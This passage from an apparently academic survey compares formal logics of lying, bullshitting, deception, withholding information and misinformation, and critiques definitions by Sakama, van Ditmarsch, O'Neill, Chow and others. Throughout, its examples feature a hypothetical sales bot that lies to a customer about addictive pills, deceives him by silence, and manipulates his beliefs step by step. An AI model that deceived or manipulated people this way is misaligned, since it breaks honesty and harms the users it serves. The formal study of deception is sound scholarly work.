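Sakama and colleagues also show that, under one assumption, the boss's statement counts as an ordinary lie about his own beliefs. The assumption is that anyone who communicates σ thereby communicates that they believe σ, so the boss communicates Bᵢσ. He believes that ¬σ, so by axiom D he doesn't believe σ, and by axiom 5 he believes that he doesn't. He also intends the agent to believe Bᵢσ. These are the three conditions for a lie, with Bᵢσ in place of σ.

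The account of bullshit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who saw its essence as indifference to how things really are. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant who charges by the hour and recommends stocks without knowing whether they are a good investment. He doesn't care whether the client believes in stocks, as long as the client believes that the advice rests on expertise. A salesperson on commission who praises a product without knowing anything about it does want the customer to believe the claim, so the praise is intentional bullshit. Agents in BIC always have an opinion about what they themselves believe, so they can lie about their beliefs but can't bullshit about them.

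Caminada's earlier paper, *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, uses knowledge in place of belief. It defines a lie as an utterance the speaker knows to be untrue, and bullshit as an utterance the speaker knows neither to be true nor to be untrue. (Heidenreich reports these definitions with belief operators, which hides the difference.) Knowledge implies truth, so by this definition Ibbieta did not lie. The definition of bullshit also covers anyone who is honestly wrong, which is the same fault as in EVAL's definition of smooth-talking.

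Caminada then replaces this strict notion of knowledge with a gradual one, the ability to defend a claim against objections. Alex and Bob both think a bank is about to fail because of its mortgage investments. Bob has also heard the finance minister promise to rescue it, and knows the bank's debts are too large for the state to cover. If both say the bank will fail, Alex's statement is closer to bullshit than Bob's, because Alex would have no answer to someone who mentioned the minister's promise. In BIC, as in EVAL, the two are equally honest because both believe what they say.

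### Why there are exactly three cases

Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who communicates σ and intends the hearer to believe it (Cᵢⱼσ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ) is always communicating sincerely, lying or bullshitting.

1. If i believes σ, this is intentional sincere communication.
2. If i believes ¬σ, it is a lie.
3. If i believes neither, it is intentional bullshit.
4. By D, i can't believe both σ and ¬σ, so no two of the cases overlap.

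The argument uses only D, so it also divides persuasion in EVAL into three cases once smooth-talking is defined with belief instead of knowledge: the persuader believes the claim, believes it is false, or has no opinion.

The division applies to single sentences, and a combination of sentences can be classified differently from its parts. An applicant who truthfully claims to be good at typing, and falsely claims to be good at technical writing, lies about the conjunction of the two. Two pieces of bullshit can also combine into a lie. Suppose a seller knows that one of two batches of pills is contaminated but has no idea which. If he tells a customer that batch A is safe, intending her to believe it, he is bullshitting, and the same is true if he says it of batch B. But someone who communicates both sentences also communicates their conjunction, which the seller believes is false, so he is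 lying if he says both.

The result applies only to speakers who intend the hearer to believe σ, so it doesn't cover the hourly consultant, the crime boss, or anyone who says something obviously false as a joke. BIC has no name for this last case.

Irony is harder to classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yin has no girlfriend but wants his friend Bolin to think that he has one. Bolin, who already suspects that Yin is secretly dating someone, asks him about it, and Yin replies in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend". On the traditional definition this is a lie, because Yin makes a statement that he believes is false and wants Bolin to believe it. In BIC, whether he lies depends on how his words are translated. If Cᵢⱼ represents their literal meaning, he lies, but if it represents what people normally convey by such irony, he communicates that he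 has no girlfriend, which he believes, so his statement is sincere. Cᵢⱼ can't represent both meanings, because D rules out communicating both a claim and its negation.

### Lying so that someone will buy

People usually lie for a purpose beyond the lie itself. Sakama and colleagues represent this by adding an objective φ, which is another sentence that the speaker wants the hearer to believe. Speaker i lies to j on σ with the objective φ when

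Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼφ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼφ ∧ BᵢBⱼ(σ → φ)

The first two conditions make σ a statement that i believes is false. The others are that i intends j to believe φ, does not believe that j already believes φ, and thinks j accepts "if σ, then φ".

In their example, a salesperson who thinks a product is poor tells a customer that its quality is high. Here σ is "the quality is high" and φ is "buy". Sakama and colleagues explain the last condition as the salesperson's belief that the customer will buy the product if its quality is high. But the formula puts "if the quality is high, then buy" inside the customer's beliefs. If the lie works, the customer believes "buy", but buy does not follow from Bⱼbuy in BIC. The formula therefore counts the deception as a complete success even if the customer, convinced that he will buy the product, changes his mind at the till.

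BIC can come closer to the intended meaning with Iᵢbuy as the intention, which makes the purchase itself the objective, and Bᵢ(Bⱼσ → buy) as the salesperson's expectation. However, this expectation is simply assumed, and the opposite assumption is equally compatible with BIC. To explain why a belief about quality should lead to a purchase, a logic needs to represent buying as something the customer can do or not do. It also needs the value he places on the results and a rule that connects values and beliefs to choices. Bonnet and colleagues supply all three. In EVAL, a customer who comes to think that only buying may turn out well will buy if he is rational and optimistic. If he thinks the product is superb but has no use for it, the same rule gives no reason to expect a sale.

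BIC has only one moment, which causes a separate problem. The condition ¬BᵢBⱼφ is there because someone who thinks the hearer already believes φ has no reason to lie. But with only one moment, the condition must still hold while the customer is hearing the lie. Suppose the salesperson believes at that moment that the customer believes the claim about quality. The salesperson also believes that the customer accepts "if the quality is high, then buy", so by K the salesperson believes that the customer believes "buy", which the condition rules out. So in BIC, nobody can tell a lie with an objective while expecting the hearer to believe it.

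This undermines the rules of conduct that Sakama and colleagues propose for dishonest agents, one of which is to lie as little as possible. A salesperson who thinks that "high quality" would be enough to achieve the goal should not add that the product is also valuable. Formally, an agent who believes that the smaller and the bigger lie would each achieve φ does not tell the bigger one. In BIC, no agent can break this rule. An agent who told the bigger lie would be aware of doing so, and if it also believed that the lie achieves φ, it would believe that the hearer believes φ, which the definition rules out. An operator like EVAL's "next" would solve the problem by separating what the hearer believes before the lie from what the hearer believes afterwards.

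The definition doesn't require i to intend that j believe σ, and Sakama and colleagues defend this with another example. A woman gets a sales call and falsely says that she has something on the stove. She doesn't care whether the caller believes this, as long as he believes that she can't talk. Her objective is for him to hold a belief, so the definition fits this example better than the purchase. Still, if the caller doubts that she has something on the stove, he can't use "if she has something on the stove, she can't talk" to conclude that she can't talk. He would have to reason from the fact that she *said* so, which requires Bⱼ(Cᵢⱼσ → φ) instead of Bⱼ(σ → φ).

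### What has to happen to the hearer

None of these definitions depends on what the hearer ends up believing. For lies, one can put this very sharply:

Lies(i, j, σ) ↔ Bᵢ Lies(i, j, σ)

Speakers in BIC lie exactly when they believe that they are lying. Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who lies believes that they are lying. The converse holds because agents in BIC are never wrong about their own beliefs, intentions and communications.

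Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, instead define misleading by the hearer's judgment. An event is misleading when the hearer judges that it conveys something false, or something its source doesn't believe. If a student claims to have spent the night working on a dissertation, but the professor saw the student at a party, the claim is misleading even though it fools nobody. This definition suits a study of trust erosion because a failed lie can destroy trust as thoroughly as a successful one. They conclude that a logic of misleading needs desire and causality, which BIC lacks, as well as belief and intention.

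For deceiving, Sakama and colleagues sketch an extension with a causal connective. The formula p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p, and it implies that p and q are both true. Deception by lying is then

Lies(i, j, σ) ⇒ Bⱼσ

They define deception by bullshitting the same way, but replace the lie with intentional bullshit. If the hearer sees through the lie, as the carpenter did with the estate agent, the right-hand side is false and the speaker has only attempted to deceive.

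Sakama and colleagues describe deception informally as causing a *false* belief, but their formula doesn't require σ to be false. Ibbieta therefore deceives the guards about where Gris is, just as he would in EVAL. More strangely, under the formula for bullshit, a seller who has no idea what is in some pills deceives a customer by getting her to believe they are harmless, even if they are. Adding ¬σ to both definitions would make them match the informal description. Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge, would still deceive Gertrude, because the bridge was dangerous.

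If the hearer already believed σ, the lie contributes causally to the hearer's continuing to believe it, according to Sakama and colleagues. That is right if John had begun to doubt that the pills were harmless and the bot's lie reassured him. But it is wrong if a magazine had convinced him so firmly that he would have kept believing it whether or not the bot lied. Their truth condition for p ⇒ q requires q to be true in every suitably selected world where p is true. John believes that the pills are harmless in all of these worlds, including those where the bot lies to him. The bot therefore deceives him by this definition, although its message had no effect. EVAL avoids this mistake because [i dstit] excludes results that were inevitable.

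One could add the condition that John would not have believed σ without the lie. This gives the right answer for the magazine reader, but it fails in cases of preemption, where a second liar would have lied to John if the first had not.

In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) use the philosopher Ingmar Pörn's logic of action to formalize Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms of deception. They separate hearers who gain a belief from those who keep one. As Heidenreich presents their formulas, one operator means that an agent brings something about and another means that the agent lets it continue. Four of the eight forms involve a statement. Heidenreich prints the link between the statement and its effect as an ordinary conditional, which is automatically true if no statement is made, so a seller who said nothing would satisfy it. The link has to be causal, and Sakama and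 Caminada describe deception as a form of reasoning about causation.

### Earlier definitions and the missing link

Some earlier logicians left out the connection between what the deceiver does and what the victim believes. In *A Formal System for Understanding Lies and Deceit* (2003), O'Neill defines deception, in the notation used here, as

IᵢBⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ Bⱼσ

By O'Neill's definition, i deceives j if i intends j to believe something that i believes is false, and j believes it. Sakama and colleagues object that i may have had nothing to do with j's belief. Suppose a neighbour with a grudge knows that the pills are addictive and posts John an anonymous letter recommending them, intending him to believe they are harmless. Before the letter arrives, the bot convinces John that they are. The neighbour would then count as having deceived John, even though John has not yet received the letter.

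O'Neill's definition of lying is better. It requires only Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ, but his communication operator already implies that the speaker intends the hearer to believe that the speaker believes σ. The definition therefore corresponds to a lie about truthfulness, and it covers the crime boss case. Heidenreich criticizes it because the speaker need not intend the hearer to believe σ itself. This criticism seems too strict, because Mahon's second definition accepts the same kind of intention.

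Georg Meggle's definition, which Heidenreich also reviews, adds a message *m*. The deceiver communicates *m* and correctly believes that if he does so, the hearer will believe σ. But if this is the ordinary conditional, the belief is correct as long as the message arrives and the hearer believes σ. The neighbour has therefore deceived John by this definition too once John has read the letter, even if it changed nothing because John was already convinced.

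Firozabadi, Tan and Lee did include a link, in work on detecting fraud in trade procedures. For them, fraud means violating an obligation and deceiving someone into believing that one has fulfilled it. They use Pörn's operator Eᵢ, "i brings it about that", and give two definitions of deceiving:

¬Bᵢσ ∧ EᵢBⱼσ

Bᵢ¬σ ∧ EᵢBⱼσ

The first version is meant for deceivers with no opinion on σ, and the second for those who believe σ is false. As written, the first covers both, because by axiom D anyone who believes ¬σ doesn't believe σ. Two further versions replace Eᵢ with an operator for attempts, so that someone who tries to deceive and fails still counts as a deceiver.

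The neighbour does not deceive John under either definition that uses Eᵢ, because the bot brought about John's belief. But these definitions do not require intention, so Steffi counts as deceiving Paul even though she misled him about the talk on Lewis by accident. EVAL's definition is close to the second formula, but it also requires the deceiver to know what effect the act will have, so Steffi does not count as deceiving Paul under it.

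Firozabadi, Tan and Lee also leave open how the deceiver brings the belief about, so Andrew counts as deceiving Ben about vampires even if he does it by operating on Ben's brain. In a later paper, Jones and Firozabadi specify the means. The deceiver gets the other person to believe that the deceiver has produced some item, such as a document. Under the rules of an institution, producing this item counts as a sign that σ ought to be true. If the item does have this meaning, the other person concludes that σ is true. This excludes the surgery and fits forged trade documents well. However, the formula that Heidenreich gives includes the document's meaning only as the condition of an "if". Someone who shows a customs officer a meaningless piece of paper therefore satisfies the formula even when the officer does not conclude that σ is true. The definition needs a separate condition that the document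 has the required meaning.

The table compares each definition's conditions. "The claim" is the sentence that the speaker communicates or that the victim comes to believe. Only Caminada's definition of lying requires the claim to be false.

| Definition | Statement required? | Agent's view of the claim | Intention that the other believe it? | Must the other believe it? | Link between act and belief |
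|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Caminada) | Yes | Known to be false | No | No | None |
| Lie (BIC) | Yes | False | Yes | No | None |
| Lie about truthfulness (BIC) | Yes | False | Only that the speaker believes it | No | None |
| Lie with an objective (BIC) | Yes | False | No, but another claim | No | None |
| Intentional bullshit (BIC) | Yes | No opinion | Yes | No | None |
| Deception by lying (BIC with ⇒) | Yes | False | Yes | Yes | Belief is a consequence of the lie |
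| Lie (O'Neill) | Yes | False | Only that the speaker believes it | No | None |
| Deception (O'Neill) | No | False | Yes | Yes | None |
| Deception (Meggle) | Yes | False | Yes | Yes | Ordinary conditional |
| Deception (Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, with Eᵢ) | No | Not believed true | No | Yes | Agent brings the belief about |
| Deception (Jones and Firozabadi) | No | Not believed true | No | Only if the item has its meaning | Belief rests on an item that the agent seems to have produced |
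| Deception (EVAL) | No | False | No, but knowledge of the effect | Yes | Act guarantees a belief that was avoidable |

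## How does a false message change a hearer's beliefs?

BIC describes what a speaker says but not how the hearer takes it, and in EVAL the bot's message has no content. Dynamic epistemic logic can represent both a message's content and how the hearer takes it. It treats a message as an operation that turns one model of people's beliefs into another. The simplest example is public announcement logic, in which an announcement deletes worlds from the model.

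Lies are a problem for that operation. Let *h* mean "the pills are harmless", and suppose John has no opinion yet. The pills are addictive at the actual world *w* and harmless at *v*, and John's arrows lead from each world to both. A truthful public announcement of *h* deletes every world where *h* is false. If the bot is lying, this deletes *w*. In the model that remains, the pills are harmless and John is right to believe so. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues point out in *On the Logic of Lying* that treating a lie this way leaves no actual world in the model.

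Their repair keeps all the worlds but deletes every hearer's arrows to worlds where the announced sentence is false. John is left with an arrow from *w* to *v* and one from *v* to itself, so at *w* he believes that the pills are harmless. He had the same arrows in the two-world diagram of his mistake, which showed his false belief but not how he came by it.

Nothing in this operation depends on whether the sentence is true. If *v* had been the actual world, the same deletion would have given John a true belief. Write [!φ]ψ for "after a truthful announcement of φ, ψ is true" and [¡φ]ψ for "after the lie that φ, ψ is true". The key axiom is then:

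[¡φ]Bⱼψ ↔ (¬φ → Bⱼ[!φ]ψ)

If φ is false and someone lies to John that φ is true, he will then believe ψ exactly when he already believes that ψ would be true after an honest announcement of φ. He reacts to the lie just as he would to the truth. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues are interested in deception in public life, and one of their examples is the fake citizens' group that the tobacco company Philip Morris founded through an intermediary in 1993 to discredit a report on passive smoking.

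### Putting the speaker into the model

The speaker in this logic is outside the model and knows everything, so a lie is an announcement of something false. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) compares such a speaker to a god or a devil. The speaker can lie but can't bluff, because it is never unsure of anything.

Van Ditmarsch then adds speakers who have beliefs of their own. Speaker i announces φ truthfully if Bᵢφ, lies if Bᵢ¬φ, and bluffs if i believes neither. These are the three cases from BIC, but he deliberately leaves out the intention.

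When the bot lies, van Ditmarsch leaves the speaker's arrows alone and removes only the hearer's arrows to worlds where the bot doesn't believe the pills are harmless. John then believes that the pills are harmless and that the bot thinks so too. The bot still knows that they are addictive, and it also knows that John believes the lie. Modeling the lie as an outsider's lie that the bot *believes* the pills are harmless would instead remove everybody's arrows to those worlds, including the bot's own arrow from *w* to itself, so the bot would lose its own knowledge of the truth by lying.

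Another way to describe this is with an action model, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in the 1990s. It has arrows between possible *actions*, just as an ordinary model has arrows between worlds. John's arrow from "the bot lies" leads to "the bot tells the truth", which means when the bot lies, he thinks it is being honest. Agents in EVAL are never wrong about which action has occurred. Action models drop this assumption, so they can also represent secret acts. If Ann hides the pills while John is out, his arrow from "Ann hides the pills" can lead to "nothing happens", and he still believes the pills are in the closet.

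Unlike EVAL, this approach doesn't represent agency. Van Ditmarsch admits that his logic can't distinguish a lie from an event that nobody brings about but that two people observe differently. It has no formula for "the bot saw to it that John believed this" or "the bot could have kept quiet". It can therefore describe how a lie changes John's beliefs, but it can't express that the bot is responsible for the change.

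### Credulous, sceptical and revising hearers

Suppose instead that John has read the leaflet in the packet and correctly believes that the pills are addictive, so all his arrows lead to *w*. The bot tells him that the pills are harmless, which removes every arrow leading to *w* and leaves him with none. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that his arrows reach, and if they reach none, every sentence meets this condition. John therefore now believes every sentence, including both that the pills are harmless and that they are addictive.

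Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. Let ‡φ be an announcement of φ that may be either true or false, and let ⊥ be a contradiction:

[‡φ]Bⱼ⊥ ↔ Bⱼ¬φ

A hearer's beliefs collapse, leaving him believing everything, if and only if he already believed the opposite of what he is told. This result has been taken to vindicate Hannah Arendt, who warned that constant lying in politics destroys people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. The parallel is loose, because Arendt was describing cynics who refuse to believe anything, not people who believe everything. The theorem also has little to do with lying, since an honest correction does the same damage to someone firmly convinced of a falsehood.

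Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three kinds of hearer. A *credulous* hearer accepts every message, even if his beliefs become inconsistent. A *sceptical* hearer ignores any message that contradicts what he already believes. A *revising* hearer accepts such a message and gives up the old beliefs that conflict with it. In the table, the bot falsely tells John that the pills are harmless. In the last row, John starts with no opinion, hears the bot's lie, and is then truthfully told by Ann that the pills are addictive.

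| | Credulous | Sceptical | Revising | EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John has no opinion and hears the lie | Believes "harmless" | Believes "harmless" | Believes "harmless" | Believes "harmless", if he trusts the bot |
| John believes "addictive" and hears the lie | Believes everything | Still believes "addictive" | Believes "harmless" | Still believes "addictive", or has no opinion |
| John hears the lie, then Ann's warning | Believes everything | Still believes "harmless" | Believes "addictive" | Still believes "harmless", or has no opinion |

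A sceptical hearer believes the first claim he hears and rejects later messages that contradict it. This protects John from the bot's lie if he has already read the leaflet, but if the bot reaches him before Ann does, no later message will correct his false belief. A sceptic can still learn from a message he rejects. If Ann overhears the bot, she won't believe it, but she may start to worry that John does.

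EVAL's hearer can react in two ways to a message that goes against his beliefs. If John thought it plausible that the bot would praise addictive pills, he keeps his opinion, as a sceptic would. If he was sure that the bot would not praise them, the reset leaves him with no opinion. The reset keeps his beliefs consistent, whereas the credulous hearer's can become inconsistent, but it has two consequences that are hard to accept.

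In EVAL, nobody can turn a true belief about a settled fact into a false one. A hearer who isn't surprised by the message keeps his true belief, and one who is surprised can't form any false belief afterwards, because the actual world stays plausible to him. EVAL therefore can't represent a con artist who talks a well-informed customer out of an opinion she knows to be sensible.

John also can't learn from testimony after a reset. Worlds where the pills are addictive and worlds where they are harmless are now both plausible to him, and no message in EVAL can eliminate all the worlds of either kind. One surprise therefore leaves him without an opinion about the pills for as long as testimony is his only evidence.

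### Ranking honesty above lying

A logic that describes how a hearer revises his beliefs must specify which ones he gives up first. Van Ditmarsch uses an approach that Baltag and Sonja Smets developed, which ranks worlds for each agent from more to less plausible. John *knows* whatever is true in every world he can't rule out, and he *believes* whatever is true in the most plausible of them. EVAL has a similar pair of operators but allows only two grades of plausibility, while Baltag and Smets's approach allows any number.

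The hearer also ranks the actions that might be taking place by how plausible he finds them. When the bot says that the pills are harmless, John can't rule out that it is lying, but he considers it more plausible that it is telling the truth. To update his beliefs, he pairs each world with each action that could have happened there. He ranks these pairs by the plausibility of their actions and uses the plausibility of the worlds only to break ties.

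Take John after he has read the leaflet, so that he ranks *w* (addictive) above *v* (harmless). An all-knowing speaker can announce *h* truthfully only at *v* and falsely only at *w*, so there are two pairs:

- the pills are harmless and the speaker is telling the truth (*v*, truth)
- the pills are addictive and the speaker is lying (*w*, lie)

John ranks truth-telling above lying, so the pair with *v* ranks highest, although he used to find *w* more plausible. He now believes the pills are harmless. EVAL can't represent this change from a true belief to a false one.

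He still remembers the other pair, though. If a laboratory later proves to him that the pills are addictive, the pair with *v* drops out and only the other remains, so he concludes that the speaker lied. EVAL's reset can't reproduce this fallback to the other pair.

For speakers who can be wrong, van Ditmarsch has the hearer treat honesty as most plausible, then bluffing, then lying, which he considers about as charitable as a hearer can be. If John allows that the bot may have false beliefs, he will respond to the laboratory's result by supposing that it made an honest mistake. If he then learns that the bot never believed its own claim, he will suspect it of bluffing before he suspects it of lying. A modeller can instead make lying the most plausible, and John will then believe the opposite of whatever he hears.

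A revising hearer is still less gullible than the people in the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch uses as an illustration. Its hero waves both arms while telling his friends that he has only one, and they believe him and feel sorry for him. In the plausibility approach, hearers never reconsider worlds they have ruled out. Friends who revised their beliefs this way would see both arms, so the only pair left for them would be the one where he is lying.

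The weakness of the approach is that actions always take precedence over worlds, so John believes whoever spoke last, however long he has held his opinion and however good his reasons were. If the bot and Ann keep contradicting each other, he changes his mind each time one of them speaks, and he trusts both of them as much at the end as at the start.

### Lies that become true

A lie can also be about beliefs, including the hearer's own, and telling such a lie may change whether it is true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2013) defines a true lie, or self-fulfilling lie, as a lie that becomes true when someone tells it.

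Even in the two-world model, a lie can become true because the hearer believes it. Suppose John has no opinion on whether the pills are harmless, and the bot tells him, "Either these pills are harmless or you believe they are" (*h* ∨ Bⱼ*h*). The sentence is false at *w*, because the pills are addictive there and John doesn't believe they are harmless. It is true at *v*, where the pills are harmless. A credulous John therefore loses his arrows to *w* and comes to believe that the pills are harmless. His new belief makes the second half of the sentence true at *w*, so the whole sentence is now true there.

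EVAL classifies this case sensibly. The bot deceives John about whether the pills are harmless. If it expects to send the message, it doesn't deceive him about the whole sentence, because it doesn't believe that the sentence will be false afterwards.

Other sentences become false when someone announces them. If the bot says, "The pills are harmless and you don't believe it", John will come to believe they are harmless, which makes the second half false. He can't believe the whole sentence afterwards, even if he trusts the bot completely. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts such a lie as successful if the hearer comes to believe the factual part. The country's promise of peace also became false after it was made, but because of what the country did rather than the announcement itself.

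A lie can become true because of how the hearer responds to it. In an old riddle that van Ditmarsch adapts, Anne and Bill are each secretly told a whole number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, so she can't have 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. Anne believes him and concludes that he has 1, because only then would he be certain that she has 2. She announces that she knows his number, but she is wrong. Bill can now rule out that she has 4, because she would then have realized that he, with 3 or 5, could not know her number. He therefore knows that she has 2, as he had falsely claimed to know before.

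Both of these lies come true through changes in belief alone. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can also come true, but only if depositors act on it. Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish logical from non-logical true lies, and the rumour is presumably non-logical. A logic needs to represent how people act on their beliefs to describe it.

### Catching a false message

*Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation* (Chow, 2020) compares two rules for how a hearer should respond when he realizes that someone has told him something false. The rules are called "fibbee protocols", after the person who is told a fib. Under "intolerance", the hearer ignores the message, and under "negation", he accepts its opposite.

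A hearer detects misinformation by noticing that the message would make their beliefs contradictory, so what counts as misinformation depends on the hearer. In one of Chow's examples, Bill tells Alice that whales are mammals, and she is sceptical. From her point of view, he has misinformed her, and she wonders whether he is malicious or merely wrong. Ismail and Attia's definition of misleading also depends on the hearer's judgment.

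The two rules sound very different, but Chow proves that they are equivalent in two-valued logic, where every sentence is either true or false. The reason is fairly simple:

1. If the message φ contradicts what the hearer believes, φ is false in every world that he considers possible.
2. In two-valued logic, ¬φ is therefore true in all of those worlds.
3. Accepting ¬φ removes only worlds where ¬φ is not true. There are none, so nothing changes.
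4. Ignoring the message changes nothing either.

If sentences could also be neither true nor false, step 2 would fail. The hearer might think some worlds possible where φ has no truth value, and accepting ¬φ would remove them.

So both of Chow's hearers behave like van Ditmarsch's sceptic. This equivalence also depends on how they detect misinformation, which is by checking messages against their earlier beliefs. It doesn't cover a customer who is convinced that the seller lies about everything but has no opinion about the pills for his message to contradict. If he tells her that they are harmless, ignoring him would leave her with no opinion, whereas accepting the opposite would make her believe they are addictive.

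A hearer who keeps catching a speaker giving misinformation ought to trust that speaker less. Chow proposes a further logic in which trust changes over time along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, so it changes slowly near complete trust or complete distrust and quickly in between. Trust can't change in EVAL, so a swindler there can't build it up from nothing. The proposal's treatments of misinformation and trust depend on each other, because misinformation only works on a hearer who trusts the speaker, and a hearer can only adjust that trust after noticing misinformation.

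### Beliefs in degrees

All of these hearers either believe a claim or don't. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues encounter the limits of this approach when they analyse a simple version of Liar's Dice. Two players stake one euro each, the first on heads and the second on tails. The first player tosses a coin and looks at it in secret. She can announce tails and lose her euro, or announce heads and raise the stake. The second player then either gives up or challenges her. The first player's best strategy is to announce heads whenever she sees heads, and to lie a third of the time when she sees tails.

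In van Ditmarsch and colleagues' logical model, the second player doesn't change his beliefs when he hears "heads", because he knows that she might be lying. But a sensible player should raise his estimate that the coin landed heads from 50 to 75 percent. In six typical tosses, the coin lands heads three times, and she says so each time. She also says "heads" for one of the three tails, so three of her four "heads" announcements are true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues concede that their analysis is too crude here and suggest using probabilities.

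In their logic of persuasion, the logicians Katarzyna Budzynska and Magdalena Kacprzak instead measure belief by counting worlds. If John considers four worlds possible and the pills are harmless in one of them, he believes that they are harmless to degree 1/4. Another operator describes what may be true after a particular agent performs a series of actions, verbal or not. It can express, for example, that John may believe the claim to degree 3/4 after the bot shows him a testimonial and then a certificate. The result can depend on who presents the evidence, so the same certificate might move him less if a rival seller showed it.

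This logic can describe persuasion that only partly succeeds, which EVAL cannot. But the degrees of belief depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. If John considers two worlds possible, one where the pills are addictive and one where they are harmless, his degree of belief in "harmless" is 1/2. If he is also unsure whether the harmless pills come in a blue or a white packet, the harmless world splits in two and his degree of belief rises to 2/3, although he has learned nothing about the pills. Probabilities avoid this problem because the modeller can give each of the two new worlds half the weight of the original.

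Brännström and colleagues attach strengths to claims instead of counting worlds, and they model how these strengths change during a conversation. Besides the threshold for belief, their framework has two axioms about an agent's beliefs at the next step:

- **Support:** if the agent believes *p*, believes that *p* supports *q*, and doesn't believe that anything attacks *q*, then it will believe *q*.
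- **Attack:** if the agent believes *p*, believes that *p* attacks *q*, and doesn't believe that anything supports *q*, then it will disbelieve *q*.

A rule of inertia keeps all other beliefs as they are.

A short conversation about the pills shows how strengths are calculated. The framework allows different methods. In this example, a supporting claim of strength 0.5 closes half the gap between a claim's initial strength and 1, and an attacking claim of strength 0.5 halves its initial strength. John believes a claim if its strength is above 0.4. The initial strengths are 0.2 for "The pills are harmless", 0.5 for the bot's opening claim, 0.6 for John's objection, and 0.8 for the bot's reply.

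| Step | What someone claims | Strength of "doctors recommend the pills" | Strength of "the pills are harmless" | Does John believe they are harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | – | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | Bot: doctors recommend the pills | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2 | John: reviewers say otherwise | 0.20 | 0.36 | No |
| 3 | Bot: competitors wrote those reviews | 0.44 | 0.55 | Yes |

At step 1, for example, the claim about doctors closes half the gap between 0.2 and 1, which gives 0.6. At step 3, the bot's reply weakens John's objection from 0.6 to 0.12. The objection then takes only 12 percent away from the claim about doctors, which recovers to 0.44.

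The two axioms handle the direct effects correctly. By the support axiom, John comes to believe that the pills are harmless once he believes that doctors recommend them. By the attack axiom, the reviews make him reject the claim about doctors. But nothing attacks "the pills are harmless" itself, so by inertia he still believes it at step 2, although, going by the numbers, he stops. At step 3, the axioms make him reject the reviews, but they don't restore his belief that doctors recommend the pills.

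The same gap affects the main example of Brännström and colleagues, the man who planned to kill the Queen. In their analysis, he regains the belief that his plan is wise once the chatbot answers his question, but the axioms don't imply that he does. They leave indirect support, attack and defence to future work, but this example already depends on them.

On this account, a conversation counts as successful manipulation if it involves a change of belief, an intention to cause it, and concealment. A speaker conceals a claim's bearing on a conclusion if the hearer believes each step linking the claim to the conclusion but sees no direct connection between the two. The bot's remark about competitors meets this condition because it bears on the safety of the pills only through the reviews and the doctors. But every other argument with an intermediate step meets it too. A lawyer who openly takes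 a jury through a chain of evidence conceals something by this definition, so the condition is too broad to separate manipulation from ordinary reasoning.

Unlike EVAL's reset, strengths can represent someone being gradually talked into a belief and out of it again. But the threshold brings back some of the trouble with the ten fake reviews, because only the review that takes the claim past 0.4 changes what John believes.

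Crossing the threshold also may not affect what John does. He ends the conversation believing, at 0.55, that the pills are harmless. If his backache is mild, he might still not take one, and if the pain is unbearable, he might have taken one at step 2, when he didn't believe they were harmless. These models include neither his pain nor his options, so they can't predict which he will do. EVAL represents both, but its two grades of plausibility are too coarse to distinguish 0.36 from 0.55. To predict John's choice, one would have to combine his degrees of belief with how much he minds the pain and how much he fears addiction.

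## Can an agent deceive with true statements, silence or distraction?

A seller can mislead a customer without saying anything false. The bot could tell John that nobody has ever complained about the pills, which is true because nobody has bought any yet. If he says he is glad to have found something that isn't addictive, the bot could take his order without correcting him. A human seller could cover the warning with a thumb while handing him the packet.

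### Eight forms of deception

Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms of deception allow for deceiving with true statements, silence or distraction. The forms cover four effects on the victim's beliefs, each of which the deceiver can cause (commission) or allow (omission). Sakama and Caminada translate the eight forms into Pörn's logic of action. In their formulas, as Heidenreich prints them, the deceiver i believes a claim is false, and either tells j the claim or fails to tell j the opposite. Eᵢ means that i brings something about, and Fᵢ means that i lets it continue. In the table, *h* is "the pills are harmless", which the bot knows to be false.

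| Effect on John | Formula | The bot says they are harmless (Cᵢⱼ*h*) | The bot doesn't say they are addictive (¬Cᵢⱼ¬*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He starts believing they are harmless | EᵢBⱼ*h* | He had no opinion and trusts the bot | He asks for something non-addictive, and the bot sells him the pills |
| He goes on believing it | FᵢBⱼ*h* | He had already read it in a magazine | He says he is glad they are harmless, and the bot takes his order |
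| He stops believing they are addictive | Eᵢ¬Bⱼ¬*h* | He had read the leaflet and is now unsure | He asks if these are the addictive ones, gets no answer, and thinks he may have misremembered |
| He never learns they are addictive | Fᵢ¬Bⱼ¬*h* | He isn't convinced, but no longer bothers to read the leaflet | He never asks |

The last two columns don't quite match the distinction between causing and allowing, because they differ only in what the deceiver says. The right-hand column contains everyone who fails to tell the truth. Kant's man who packs a bag to fool a thief belongs there, even though he acts to deceive, because he tells the thief nothing. Liars belong there too, if nobody can communicate both a claim and its negation.

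Sakama and Caminada also define intentional versions of the eight forms, which add IᵢBⱼ*h*, meaning that the deceiver intends John to believe that the pills are harmless. In the first two rows, this intention matches the result. In the other two, the deceiver would intend a false belief but produce only doubt or ignorance. A seller who wants John not to find out, and doesn't care whether he has an opinion, fits none of the intentional versions.

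### Withholding information and telling half the truth

BIC's definition of withholding information uses the weaker intention that this seller has. Agent i withholds σ from j when

¬Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ ∧ Iᵢ¬Bⱼσ

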